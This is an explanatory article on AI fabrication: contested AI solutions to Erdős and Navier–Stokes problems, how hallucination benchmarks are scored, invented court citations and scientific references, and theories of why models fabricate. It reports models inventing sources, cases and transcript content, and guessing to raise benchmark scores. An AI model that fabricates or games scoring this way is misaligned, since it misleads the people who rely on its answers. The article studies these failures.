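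That figure comes from testing the classifiers on 100 prompts after training them on only 30. They were right on all 70 clear or complex prompts and on 23 of the 30 ambiguous ones, where contamination would matter most. With so few ambiguous prompts, the true accuracy on them could plausibly be anywhere from about 59 to 88 percent. Kattamuri and colleagues name only one model, DialoGPT-medium, a small dialogue model that Microsoft released in 2019.

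A more serious problem is that Kattamuri and colleagues labelled each prompt by the kind of response they expected, without establishing how the model produced its answer. They counted "2 + 2 equals" as recall and "What is the sum of 10 and 15?" as reasoning, although a model could have memorised both sums. Many of the reasoning examples also begin with "If", so the classifiers may have learned to recognise the form of a question. Hong and colleagues' reasoning direction has a similar weakness. A convincing test would include problems whose answers the experimenters had put in one model's training data and kept out of another's.

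### The Erdős problems

In October 2025, the mathematician Mehtaab Sawhney used ChatGPT to look for earlier work on an Erdős problem, and it found a published solution. According to Scientific American, Sawhney and Mark Sellke, a mathematician on leave at OpenAI, then used it to find solutions to nine more and partial solutions to another eleven. Sellke said the ten problems were "listed as open" on Bloom's website.

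Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice president for science, then posted that GPT-5 had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems". eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype* reports that Bloom called this "a dramatic misrepresentation", because GPT-5 had found references to papers that had already solved the problems. Weil deleted the post. Olson (2025) wrote in *OpenAI's 'Breakthrough' Is a Sobering Reality Check* that the model had regurgitated answers from the internet as its own. But the model had supplied the references, and Weil's post presented its successful retrieval as original work.

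The mistake was easier to make because "open" on Bloom's site means roughly that at least one professional mathematician has searched for a published solution without finding one. A month later, *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025) put rediscoveries, literature searches and new results into separate chapters.

Others made similar mistakes even when they tried to avoid them. On Christmas morning 2025, Kevin Barreto, an undergraduate at Cambridge, posted an AI-generated proof for Problem 333 that he believed to be the first of its kind. Within hours, another user pointed out that Erdős had settled the problem in a 1977 paper, as Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) recounts.

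Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026), in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, show how much work the distinction takes. In December 2025 they gave 700 problems marked as open to Aletheia, a research agent based on Google's Gemini. Its built-in checker passed 212 responses, and human graders reached a clear verdict on 200 of them. Of these, 137 were fundamentally flawed and 63 technically correct, but only 13 of the 63 answered the question that Erdős had intended. The hardest step was to find out whether these 13 solutions were new:

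| Finding | Problems |
|---|---|
| New solution to the whole problem | 2 |
| New solution to part of the problem | 2 |
| Correct solution, but people later found an earlier one | 4 |
| Aletheia found an existing solution in the literature | 5 |

The number of apparently new solutions fell from nine to four as the team and outside experts found earlier work. For the four rediscoveries, Feng and colleagues read the agent's written reasoning and saw no sign that it had taken the solution from a paper. They accept that it could still have learned the solution in training, a danger they call "subconscious plagiarism". Problem 397 is a plausible case, because it turned out to be a variant of a question from China's selection test for the 2012 International Mathematical Olympiad. Aletheia produced a simple counterexample, and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro, working with another AI tool, later produced the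 same one. The Chinese question may have been in both models' training data, but the counterexample is elementary enough for two systems to find it independently.

Terence Tao, a mathematician at the University of California, Los Angeles, started a public wiki that records such differences. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) counts its entries up to 30 June 2026:

| Category | Problems | Comparable literature |
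|---|---|---|
| AI standalone | 57 | None identified |
| AI alongside literature | 24 | Found afterwards |
| AI building on literature | 37 | Known beforehand |
| Human–AI collaboration | 116 | Varies |
| Literature search | 77 | The object of the search |

The wiki rates human involvement as not significant in the first three categories. The counts include partial and incorrect results, and a problem can appear in several rows, so the counts are not success rates. An entry moves from the first row to the second if someone finds an older solution.

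Problem 728, which Barreto and Liam Price solved with GPT-5.2 Pro in January 2026, shows the limits of such a record. A forum member with a history of finding earlier solutions searched for one and found none. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) acknowledges that no search can prove that none exists. The solution may be new, but Barreto stresses that it closely follows earlier human arguments and appears to draw on work by the mathematician Carl Pomerance. So a model can produce a new result using a method that it has largely retrieved.

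### Proofs that a computer has checked

The most famous AI results of 2026 come with proofs in Lean. On 23 November, Anthropic and then OpenAI proved VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture that the computer scientist Leslie Valiant posed in 1979. It concerns the permanent, which is calculated from a square table of numbers. For a table with rows a, b and c, d, the permanent is ad + bc, while the better-known determinant is ad − bc. Fast methods exist for computing the determinants of large tables, but the proofs establish that no method using only additions and multiplications can compute permanents in a number of steps that grows polynomially with the size of the table.

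Such a proof can't contain a fabricated step, because Lean rejects any step that does not follow from the ones before it. Anthropic's proof passed three independently written checkers, according to Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (2026). Proofs in ordinary mathematical prose lack this protection. In October 2026 OpenAI withdrew three mathematical manuscripts after a sign error invalidated a construction common to all three.

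NDTV's *Claude Claims Breakthrough In 47-Year-Old Math Problem* explains that Lean checks only the statement written in its language. A person still has to confirm that this statement matches the claim in the accompanying paper. The 50 Aletheia solutions that were correct but answered the wrong question show why this matters, although they were written in ordinary prose. Lean also doesn't check the paper's references or its account of earlier work, so a model could still fabricate those.

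If nobody had proved a theorem before, a model can't have copied the whole proof, but it may still have taken the method from earlier work. In May 2026, an OpenAI model disproved Erdős's conjecture on unit distances, which concerns how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Quanta Magazine reports that the model used existing ideas from algebraic number theory that no one had successfully applied to this problem.

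The dispute over the Navier–Stokes problem is about a method of this kind. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and the question was whether a smooth flow can reach infinite speed in a finite time. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI published a proof that it can when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) states that about 10,000 cooperating AI agents found the proof in 88 hours, and that GPT-6 Astra needed another 17 hours to write and check the Lean version.

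Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee, had been collaborating privately on related problems. They had already proved a similar result for the Euler equations, which describe fluids without viscosity. Buckmaster attributes the basic approach to the mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. Buckmaster and Alpöge had put their drafts into Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, and Buckmaster asked the company whether its model had been trained on them. He says he doesn't know whether OpenAI used their data and is not accusing anyone.

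OpenAI began its effort after hearing a rumour that turned out to be about the two mathematicians, but it denies that its researchers or agents saw their unpublished work. It first wrote that it could not rule out that de-identified data from their use of its products had helped improve its models. Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. May Have Solved a Longstanding Math Problem With a Million-Dollar Prize* reports that a day later OpenAI called it "impossible" that Buckmaster's Codex prompts from the previous two months had influenced the system. The later statement is firmer but covers only one person's prompts over those two months.

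Differences between the proofs don't settle the matter either. OpenAI points out that its result for the Euler equations needs no outside force, unlike Buckmaster and Alpöge's. This is good evidence against wholesale copying, but two proofs can differ greatly and still share an approach. OpenAI says it gave every official version of the Navier–Stokes problem to separate groups of agents, which would explain why some tried the version with a force. The agents could also read a stored copy of the internet, so they may have had published work by Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa in their context without seeing anyone's private drafts.

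People also contributed to the method. The Next Web's *OpenAI's Bubeck denies trying to cut Anthropic mathematician from credit* quotes a message in which OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck told Alpöge that the proof had needed "very little human input". According to OpenAI's published account, its researchers moved agents to Navier–Stokes from other problems, gave them the solution for the Euler equations and used Codex to pass useful ideas from one group to another.

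An influence analysis could in principle test whether particular drafts affected the proof, but only OpenAI has the necessary data and parameters. It would also take a lot of computation. Ruis and colleagues estimate that ranking all of a model's training documents for a single question takes about as much as training the model.

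## How is fabrication measured, and how common is it?

On one widely used test in autumn 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Argon had a hallucination rate of 4 percent, while Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had a rate of nearly 70 percent. Yet Claude gave more correct answers than any other model on the test, which is possible because the hallucination rate is not a percentage of all questions.

### A percentage of what?

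AA-Omniscience is a test from the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis. The first version, described in *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering. An automated agent wrote the questions from authoritative sources and discarded those that were ambiguous or too easy. The models answer without documents or a search engine. They are told that they should answer only if they are confident and that abstaining is better than being wrong.

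A grading model then sorts the answers into four classes. One question asks for the heating value of a type of coal coke, which is 24.8 million Btu per short ton. The grader marks "24.8" as correct, "25" as partially correct and "28.0" as incorrect. If the model says that it isn't certain, the question counts as not attempted. With c, p, i and a for the numbers of correct, partially correct, incorrect and unattempted questions, the three main scores are

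accuracy = c ÷ (c + p + i + a)

hallucination rate = i ÷ (p + i + a)

index = 100 × (c − i) ÷ (c + p + i + a)

The hallucination rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the total number of wrong answers, partially correct answers and abstentions. The formula leaves out correct answers, so a model that answered 99 of 100 questions correctly and got the last one wrong would have a hallucination rate of 100 percent.

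In Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* at the start of November 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, 68 percent, and an index of 46. The difference means that it answered about 22 percent of all questions wrongly. It failed to answer 32 percent correctly, so its hallucination rate was 22 ÷ 32, or about 69 percent. Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest index, 54, and a hallucination rate of 11 percent. Together these imply that it answered about 59 percent of the questions correctly and 5 percent wrongly, and abstained or gave a partial answer on the remaining 37 percent.

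Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest rate but was not among the top three on the index, so its accuracy must have been below 50 percent. It answered between 2 and 4 percent of all questions incorrectly.

The table adds three models from the first version of the test. The sign ≈ marks a figure derived from the others in its row.

| Model | Correct | Wrong | Hallucination rate | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
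| Claude Fable 5.1 (2026) | 68% | ≈22% | ≈69% | 46 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (2026) | ≈59% | ≈5% | 11% | 54 |
| GPT-5 (2025) | 39% | ≈49% | 81% | ≈−10 |
| Grok 4 (2025) | 39% | ≈39% | 64% | ≈0 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku (2025) | 16% | ≈22% | 26% | ≈−6 |

Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude 4.5 Haiku both answered about 22 percent of the questions wrongly, but the hallucination rate is 69 percent for Fable and 26 percent for Haiku. The rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model failed to answer correctly. Haiku failed to answer 84 percent of the questions correctly, whereas Fable failed on a much smaller group, the questions that were hardest for it. Before it tested the newer models, Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy, so the comparison is only an illustration.

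How often a model guesses also affects its scores. If it attempts nearly every question, its correct guesses will raise its accuracy and its wrong ones will raise its hallucination rate.

Someone who relies on a model's answers may care more about the share of its given answers that are wrong, which Artificial Analysis doesn't report. For Fable 5.1 this share is 22 to 24 percent, depending on how many answers were partially correct, and for Gemini 4 Carbon it is 5 to 7 percent. Jackson and colleagues designed the test questions to be answerable only by experts, so everyday questions should produce fewer errors.

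The index also has a weakness, because a model that abstained from every question would have scored 0 and placed fourth among the 36 models tested in 2025. In practice, every model attempted at least 42 percent of the questions.

These scores measure how often a model states something false when it could have abstained. They don't measure fabrication in the strict sense, because a model may give a wrong answer by recalling an error, or a right one by guessing.

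### Does the source exist, and does it support the claim?

Short questions are easy to grade, but in most real use, people ask follow-up questions and receive long answers. In *HALLUHARD*, Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) therefore built a test from 950 opening questions: 250 each on legal cases, research papers and medical guidelines, and 200 on programming. Another language model plays the user and asks a follow-up question after each of the first two answers, so every conversation has three turns. Outside programming, the model being tested has to cite a source for each factual claim.

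A judging system extracts individual claims from the answers, searches the web for the cited sources and reads them, including PDFs, in full where it can. It checks separately whether the reference is correct and whether the source supports the claim. A claim counts as hallucinated if it fails either check. In one example, a model wrote that the question set SimpleQA covers "time-sensitive knowledge". The reference was correct, but the SimpleQA paper emphasises that the answers to its questions should not change over time.

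Claude Opus 4.5 had an average hallucination rate of 60 percent without web search and 30.2 percent with it. GPT-5.2 with reasoning switched on had rates of 53.8 and 38.2 percent. These averages combine two kinds of rate. In law, research and medicine, the rate is the share of checked claims that fail. In programming, it is the share of answers that contain at least one error, such as a call to a function that doesn't exist.

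The results for research questions show what web search improves. The last column below is the overall hallucination rate minus the reference error rate, which leaves the rate of claims that correctly cite a real source that doesn't support them.

| Model | Reference errors | Content errors | Correct reference, unsupported claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 38.6% | 83.9% | ≈45% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with search | 7.0% | 29.5% | ≈23% |
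| GPT-5.2 | 28.1% | 73.8% | ≈47% |
| GPT-5.2 with search | 6.4% | 51.6% | ≈46% |

Search removed most of the bad references for both models, but for GPT-5.2 it hardly changed the share of claims with a correct reference that doesn't support them. Fan and colleagues point out that the models could not open the PDF files they found links to, and many papers are available mainly as PDFs. GPT-5.2 cited research papers more often, while Claude cited more encyclopedic sources, which are easier to read online. Claude's lower rate may therefore partly reflect its choice of sources.

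Some content errors are not fabrications. The model may have correctly recalled a true claim but attached the wrong source, or it may have misread a source that it did open. The citation is useless to the reader whether or not the model fabricated the claim.

The share of hallucinated claims tended to rise over the three turns, except in programming, where it fell, probably because the follow-up questions were narrower. Between 3 and 20 percent of the incorrect references in the first answer appeared again later in the conversation, depending on the model and the subject. When a reference reappears, the model may be retrieving from its context something it originally invented.

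In a separate experiment, Fan and colleagues asked models 350 short questions about artworks and papers, some real but obscure and others invented. The models abstained more often when the item didn't exist and gave false answers more often when it was real but obscure. A test that uses only invented names could therefore make a model look more reliable than it is.

HalluHard's questions are deliberately difficult and the models it tested date from 2025, so a rate of 30 percent on this benchmark is not an estimate of how often a current chatbot makes errors in ordinary use.

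### Faithfulness to a supplied document

Some tests give the model a document and check its answer only against that document, so graders don't have to search for other sources. A true statement counts as an error if the document doesn't support it. These tests measure how well a model retrieves from its context, but not how it answers without a document.

The company Vectara runs a well-known leaderboard of this kind, based on summaries. It replaced the original documents with a larger and harder collection because, Vectara explains, the best models' scores had become too close to tell the models apart. Low error rates on the old leaderboard may therefore only mean that those particular documents had become easy to summarize, not that models had become faithful to documents in general.

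Professional tools have had higher rates. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* cites a 2025 study by Magesh and colleagues, who found hallucination rates of 17 to 33 percent in legal research systems that retrieve documents before answering. These systems can find the wrong document or misreport the right one, and a single rate doesn't distinguish between the two errors.

The length of the output also affects the result. If each statement has a 2 percent chance of being unsupported, and the errors are independent, a 20-statement summary has a 33 percent chance of containing at least one error. An evaluator could report 2 percent by counting unsupported statements, or 33 percent by counting the summaries that contain at least one, for the same set of summaries. Longer texts would look worse by the second measure even if the error rate per statement stayed the same.

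For some work, a single error can make the whole text unusable. Artificial Analysis scores work on this basis in its version of a legal test from Harvey, a company that makes AI tools for lawyers. The test has 120 tasks, and three judges compare each piece of work with the source documents. If the work contains a material hallucination, the model gets no credit for it, even if it meets every other requirement.

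### Errors by the judges

Most of these tests use a language model as judge, because checking the sources takes people a long time. In the HalluHard study, two postgraduate students needed about ten hours to check just over 120 claims from ten answers. They agreed on 93.5 percent of the references and 92.5 percent of the content. The automated judge agreed with their joint verdict on 97 percent of the references but only 87.9 percent of the content. An older judging method, which reads only short search-engine excerpts, agreed with them on 81.8 percent of the content. With so few claims, the true agreement rates could be several percentage points higher or lower.

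A judge's errors can distort a reported rate in a predictable way. If the judge is wrong about a fraction e of the supported claims and the same fraction of the unsupported ones, then

measured rate = (1 − e) × true rate + e × (1 − true rate)

With e = 0.121, a measured rate of 29.5 percent corresponds to a true rate of about 23 percent, and 83.9 percent corresponds to about 95 percent. On this assumption, the judge's errors would make web search look less helpful to Claude Opus 4.5 than it was. But the published agreement rate does not separate the two kinds of error. If the judge mostly fails to find support for correct claims, its errors would make every model look worse than it is.

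Princeton CITP's *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?* reports a similar difference between checking existence and checking content. With access to legal databases and the web, GPT-5 caught all the non-existent cases in a test set and 97.1 percent of those with the wrong name. It caught 84 percent of the citations that misrepresented what a case said and 82.6 percent of the misquotations. These figures cover only the errors it caught, and a court would also need to know how often it flags correct citations as wrong.

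### Invented cases in court

The best-known examples of fabrication in actual use come from court filings. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a New York case from 2023, lawyers used ChatGPT for legal research and cited at least six court decisions that did not exist. When the court questioned the citations, the lawyers submitted supposed copies of the decisions, which ChatGPT had also generated. The judge fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000, mainly because they had stood by the false cases instead of correcting the record.

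The French lawyer and data scientist Damien Charlotin collects court decisions of this kind from around the world in *AI Hallucination Cases*. The list had 1,455 entries on 17 May 2026. By 10 October it had 2,184, of which 1,492 came from the United States, according to the software vendor Vaquill. The list grew by an average of five entries a day between those dates, although some may concern older decisions that Charlotin found later.

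Charlotin's list includes a case only if the court found or implied that someone had relied on hallucinated material. It therefore misses false citations that nobody noticed, that lawyers withdrew before a ruling or that the court did not address. It also includes some decisions in which AI use was alleged but never confirmed.

Droit-inc's *Jurisprudence inventée par l'IA* (2026) describes a separate database that by 4 November 2026 had listed 284 Canadian decisions on problematic uses of AI. In 230 of them, someone had cited cases that did not exist. An analysis of these decisions found that 83 percent involved people representing themselves. The yearly number rose from 8 in 2024 to 104 in 2025, and reached 146 in the first nine months of 2026.

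Judges have made the same mistake. Dechert's *AI Hallucinations Take Center Stage* (2026) describes a temporary order by a federal judge in Mississippi that cited a non-existent appeal decision, misquoted the law at issue and attributed statements to people who did not exist. A law clerk had used a generative AI tool to draft it. On 22 October 2026 the appeals court set aside the judge's later injunction and ordered the case moved to another judge. In Oklahoma, a state judge told an investigator that he had used ChatGPT to research an order that cited two fictitious cases.

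Nobody knows how many filings people prepare with AI, so the databases can't show what share of those filings contain invented cases. The counts could rise even if models improved, because more people use them and because opponents and courts now check citations more carefully.

### Invented speech

There is less evidence on speech transcripts. *New sources of inaccuracy* cites a 2024 study by Koenecke and colleagues, who found that OpenAI's transcription system Whisper had added misleading content to transcripts of medical conversations. Finding such passages means comparing the transcript with the recording, which users of automatic transcription usually want to avoid.

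The standard measure of transcription quality can also hide them. The word error rate is

(S + D + I) ÷ N

where S is the number of words that the system replaced with others, D the number it left out, I the number it added and N the number of words actually spoken. Suppose a consultation has 1,000 words. A transcript with ten slightly misheard words has an error rate of 1 percent. So does a perfect transcript with one added sentence of ten words about a drug that nobody mentioned. The second error is much more dangerous, and only the second is a fabrication. A useful measure would therefore report added passages separately, together with the number of recordings in which they occur.

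### Invented references in scientific papers

False references are the easiest kind of fabrication to count on a large scale, because researchers can check references against databases that list most of the scientific literature. They can't check for invented experimental results this way. Maxim Topaz, who studies AI in medicine at Columbia University, began looking into false references after one got into his own work. CBS News' *AI is fabricating citations in biomedical studies, researchers find* recounts that an AI tool he was using to polish a paper added a reference to a non-existent study. The reference passed several rounds of review before an editor noticed it.

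Topaz and colleagues checked 97.1 million references in 2.47 million biomedical papers from January 2023 to February 2026. According to The Decoder's *AI-hallucinated citations are creeping into papers that shape clinical guidelines, researchers warn*, they counted a reference as fabricated if its title did not appear in any of four large databases, including Google Scholar. They found 4,046 such references in 2,810 papers.

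That is about one in 24,000 references, or one in 880 papers. The rate rose steeply over the period, from about 4 fabricated references per 10,000 papers in 2023 to 56.9 in the first seven weeks of 2026. Korea JoongAng Daily's *False citing* reports the share of papers affected in the same study, which rose from one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 277 in early 2026. The rate of fabricated references rose more than twelvefold, compared with tenfold for the share of affected papers, because some papers contain several false references. In one urology paper, 18 of the 30 references that the researchers checked were fabricated.

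The group's second study, published in November 2026, covered physics, chemistry, materials science, engineering and computer science. Spider's Web's *Cytują badania, których nie ma. Skala problemu poraża* (2026) reports that a program checked 21.6 million references in 500,000 papers by comparing each cited title with database records. It examined only references with a DOI, a permanent identification number for publications, so it would have missed invented references without one. The program flagged 1,135 references in 619 papers. The share of papers with at least one flagged reference rose from 6.3 per 10,000 in 2023 to 23 per 10,000 in the first quarter of 2026.

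Two experts inspected a random sample of 400 flagged references and confirmed that 85.8 percent were fictitious. If the sample is representative, about 970 of the 1,135 flagged references are fictitious and the rest are false alarms. More than a third of the flagged references come from 27 papers, each with at least five.

Neither study can prove that a language model invented a particular reference. Authors make mistakes, and paper mills (businesses that sell fake research papers) can invent references without AI. The Decoder also mentions changes in how databases index publications as a possible cause. Still, the timing fits the spread of chatbots. Papers usually take 100 to 200 days from submission to publication, and the rate in biomedicine began to climb quickly in mid-2024. If the 2023 rates mostly reflect older causes, those causes would explain only a small part of the later rates.

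These rates are lower than those found in tests of models because most references in published papers don't come from a chatbot, and authors and reviewers remove some of the false ones. But few false references are corrected after publication. At the time of the biomedical study, publishers had taken no action on 98.4 percent of the affected papers. The rate of false references was 57 percent higher in review articles, which doctors' organisations use when they write treatment guidelines.

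### Do the newest models still invent references?

In the same week as the second Columbia study, Stanford researchers published a seemingly opposite result. In *The shelf life of LLM findings*, Queen and Zou (2026) repeated the tests behind 50 widely cited findings about language models on 20 models released between July 2024 and September 2026. One finding came from Walters and Wilder, who asked ChatGPT in 2023 to write short literature reviews and found that 55 percent of its references were fake. Given the same prompts, GPT-6.1-Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 rarely invented references, though some other models still invented them.

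Queen and Zou fitted a trend line to the results for each finding and classified the finding as "expired" if a fifth or less of the original effect remained by September 2026. The finding on fabricated references is in this class. If the effect is the share of fake references, the threshold is a fifth of 55 percent, or 11 percent, so a typical model could still invent about one reference in ten. The near absence of fabrication in the two named models is therefore stronger evidence of progress than the "expired" label.

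The Stanford result doesn't contradict the rise in invented references in published papers, because the two concern different periods. The Columbia studies end in February and March 2026, and authors submitted most of the latest papers in 2025, so GPT-6.1-Sol can't have written any of the references in those papers. Topaz, quoted in UA.News' *New AI models have almost stopped inventing academic references*, adds that the increase probably comes from wider use of language models, including older ones. If the share of invented references fell to a tenth of its earlier level but people requested twenty times as many references, the number of invented ones would still double. We should know more once researchers have checked papers written mainly with the models of late 2026.

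The prompts also differ. Walters and Wilder's literature reviews let the model choose which works to cite, so it could stick to well-known ones. *New sources of inaccuracy* cites a study in which an older ChatGPT invented only 0.6 percent of its references when asked about scientific topics with a broad consensus. Finding a source for a specific claim that someone else has already written is harder. In *Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?*, Zhao, Tang and Qian (2026) gave four older or smaller models 144 such claims, without web search. The models produced 17,443 references, and the researchers could match at most 47.5 percent of any one model's references to existing works. Additional requirements in the prompt made the results worse.

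Davis and Mahmoud (2026), in *Citation Constraints and Reference Hallucinations in Large Language Models*, found a similar pattern in 36 academic-style texts from four systems, including Gemini 3 and ChatGPT 5.1. The systems produced more invalid or inconsistent references when prompts had stricter demands for citations, and more unsupported claims when prompts had no such demands. An evaluator who counts only false references would rate the texts written without these demands as better, although much of the problem may just have moved from the references into the text.

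Web search and automatic checks explain another part of the difference. Aaron Tay of Singapore Management University's library tested 100 references from specialised academic search tools and concluded that the tools almost never invent a source. They retrieve real papers and verify each reference with ordinary program code rather than the language model. The remaining errors are mostly small mistakes in a reference's details, or citations of real papers for claims they don't support.

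General-purpose models still often make small mistakes when they write references themselves. In *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) asked GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash to write database entries for 931 real papers, using web search. They checked nine fields per entry and found errors throughout. They included popular papers, rarely cited ones and papers published after the models' training to separate what a model recalls from what it finds by searching. A wrong page number in a reference to a real paper may also be a fabrication, but a test that only checks whether the paper exists would count the reference as correct.

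Other kinds of fabrication have declined less. Queen and Zou classify invented software packages and hallucinations in niche subjects as "weakened", meaning the effects are smaller than in the original studies but have not largely disappeared. This agrees with Fan and colleagues' results on obscure artworks and papers. The most recent models rarely invent references in a general literature review, but that is weak evidence that they will correctly report what an obscure paper contains.

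## Why do models fabricate?

Developers train a language model in two stages, and both contribute to fabrication. Pretraining on a huge corpus of text produces a base model, and post-training turns it into an assistant using example answers and rewards. Kalai and colleagues, three of whom worked at OpenAI, argued in September 2025 that pretraining would lead to false statements even if every sentence in the corpus were true. They also argued that post-training fails to remove these errors because most tests reward guessing. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) restates the argument and adds experiments.

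### From writing to classifying

The argument about pretraining compares writing with the easier task of classifying statements as valid or invalid. A model that can't tell valid statements from invalid ones will sometimes write invalid ones.

Let V be the set of valid statements and E the set of plausible but false ones, with |V| and |E| for their sizes. In the classification test, half the examples are valid statements, drawn as often as they occur in the training distribution, and half are random picks from E. Any language model can take this test, because it assigns a probability to every statement. We count its verdict as "valid" if that probability is above 1/|E| and as "invalid" otherwise. Kalai and colleagues prove that

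rate of false output ≥ 2 × classification error − |V|/|E| − δ

where δ is the gap between the total probability that the model gives to all statements above the threshold and their actual share of the training distribution.

The proof treats the two possible classification errors separately. Suppose first that a false statement lies above the threshold. It appears in the test with probability 1/(2|E|), but the model writes it with probability more than 1/|E|, at least twice as often. Now suppose that valid statements making up a share b of the training distribution lie at or below the threshold. They account for b/2 of the test. The model gives all statements at or below the threshold a total probability of at least b − δ. At most |V|/|E| of this can go to valid statements, since there are no more than |V| of them and none has a probability above 1/|E|, so the rest goes to false ones. Adding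 the two cases gives the bound.

The bound can be close to a model's actual rate of false output. Suppose a corpus contains birthday statements about 100 people, all equally common. There are 100 possible true statements and 36,400 false ones. The model has learned 50 of the birthdays and, for each of the other 50 people, divides the probability evenly among 365 dates. Each of those statements gets a probability of 1/36,500, just below the threshold of 1/36,400, so the model classifies them all as invalid. It is wrong about the 50 true ones, which make up a quarter of the test. The bound is therefore twice a quarter minus 100/36,400, or 49.7 percent. The model guesses half the time and one guess in 365 is right, so its actual rate of false output is 49.9 percent.

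In this example δ is zero. In general, δ measures one aspect of calibration, the agreement between a model's confidence and how often it is right. A weather forecaster is calibrated in this limited sense if, over all the days with a forecast above some level, it rains as often as the forecasts imply on average. Pretraining pushes δ towards zero. Suppose a developer multiplied the probabilities of all statements above the threshold by a factor s, then rescaled all probabilities to sum to 1. Theslope of the training loss at s = 1 would have size δ, so whenever δ is not zero, a small change in s would improve the model's predictions. OpenAI's published data on GPT-4 fit this account. The base model was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions, but it was less well calibrated after reinforcement learning.

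### Facts seen once

The bound becomes more concrete for arbitrary facts, which follow no pattern. In the simplified setting of Kalai and colleagues, chance picks one right answer to each question from a fixed list, independently of all other questions, and "I don't know" also counts as valid. The training data consist of N examples, and users later ask questions with the same frequencies. The singleton rate s is the number of questions that the data answer exactly once, divided by N. With a probability of at least 99 percent,

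rate of false answers ≥ s − 2/m − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where m is the smallest number of wrong answers to any question, or 364 for birthdays.

The model may have accurately stored the facts it saw once. The false answers concern people whose birthdays it never saw, and the singleton rate estimates how often such people come up. This idea goes back to Alan Turing. If we hide one training example at random, then with probability s the remaining data contain no answer to its question, so a new question should be unanswerable about equally often.

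If 20 percent of birthday facts appear once, we should therefore expect a base model to be wrong on at least about 20 percent of birthday questions. This approximation is better with more data. With a billion examples, the two correction terms subtract about half a percentage point each, which leaves a guaranteed minimum of 19 percent. With a million examples, the second term alone subtracts almost 12 points, and the minimum falls below 8 percent. With 10,000 examples, no minimum error rate is guaranteed.

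The 20 percent is also a share of mentions, not of people. Among 1,000 birthday statements, 200 might concern people mentioned once and the other 800 might concern 100 celebrities mentioned eight times each. Two thirds of the people would then be singletons, but s would still be 20 percent. If users ask about obscure people more often than the corpus mentions them, the model will do worse.

Kalai and colleagues assume a corpus without errors and only one way to write each fact, and they expect higher error rates without these assumptions. They also assume that facts are independent, and dropping that assumption would lower the error rate. Real facts are often partly guessable, as when the name Astrid Lindgren suggests Sweden, so a model can do better than chance on people who aren't in its training data.

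Miao and Kearns tested the relationship in simulations in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025). The hallucination rate rose roughly linearly from near zero as the share of facts seen once increased. They also deliberately miscalibrated models by giving extra weight to 312 training examples, about 6 percent of the corpus. In some cases this halved the hallucination rate, which the theorem allows because a larger δ weakens the bound.

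Invented references don't fit this explanation well. Journals, authors' web pages and other articles all mention the same publication, so few references should be singletons, yet models have been notorious for inventing them. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge this in the 2026 paper and suggest that the cause is the model itself, since a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database would. Their general bound covers poor models as well as missing data. Letter counting is their clearer example of a poor model. DeepSeek-V3 receives DEEPSEEK as the tokens D, EEP, SEE and K, which makes it hard to count the Ds. The related model DeepSeek-R1 spells the word out in its written reasoning and correctly finds one. For references, however, "a poor model" is a much vaguer explanation than the singleton rate, because it doesn't predict how many a model will invent.

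### Why guessing pays

Post-training could in principle teach a model to abstain whenever it would otherwise make something up, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage this. If a test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention, a guess with a 10 percent chance of being right scores 0.1 points on average, while abstaining scores zero. Any guess with some chance of being right therefore has a higher average score than abstaining.

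They propose to deduct t/(1 − t) points for an error and to state the threshold t in the question. A model that has a probability c of being right can then expect

c − (1 − c) × t/(1 − t)

points for answering, which is above zero only if c is greater than t. At t = 0.75 the penalty is 3 points (the 2025 preprint misprints it as 2), and a model that is 60 percent confident can expect 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6.

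| Chance of being right | No penalty (t = 0) | Penalty 1 (t = 0.5) | Penalty 3 (t = 0.75) | Penalty 9 (t = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.1 | −0.8 | −2.6 | −8.0 |
| 60% | 0.6 | 0.2 | −0.6 | −3.0 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.5 |

In OpenAI's announcement of the 2025 paper, Kalai and colleagues illustrated the problem with results from two of the company's then-current models on the SimpleQA question set. The last column shows how a penalty of one point per error would have changed the results.

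| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Right minus wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% | −4 |
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% | −51 |

By accuracy alone, the older o4-mini comes out slightly ahead, although it gave almost three times as many wrong answers.

The 2026 paper reports a similar comparison, followed by a run in which both models were told that only right answers would count. GPT-5-mini's abstentions fell from 63.2 to 1.5 percent, and it overtook o4-mini, with 21.8 percent right answers against 20.2. Its right answers rose by 5.8 percentage points and its wrong ones by 55.9, so only about one in eleven of the additional guesses was right. Guessing like this is sensible in an exam but terrible for somebody who wants to rely on the answers.

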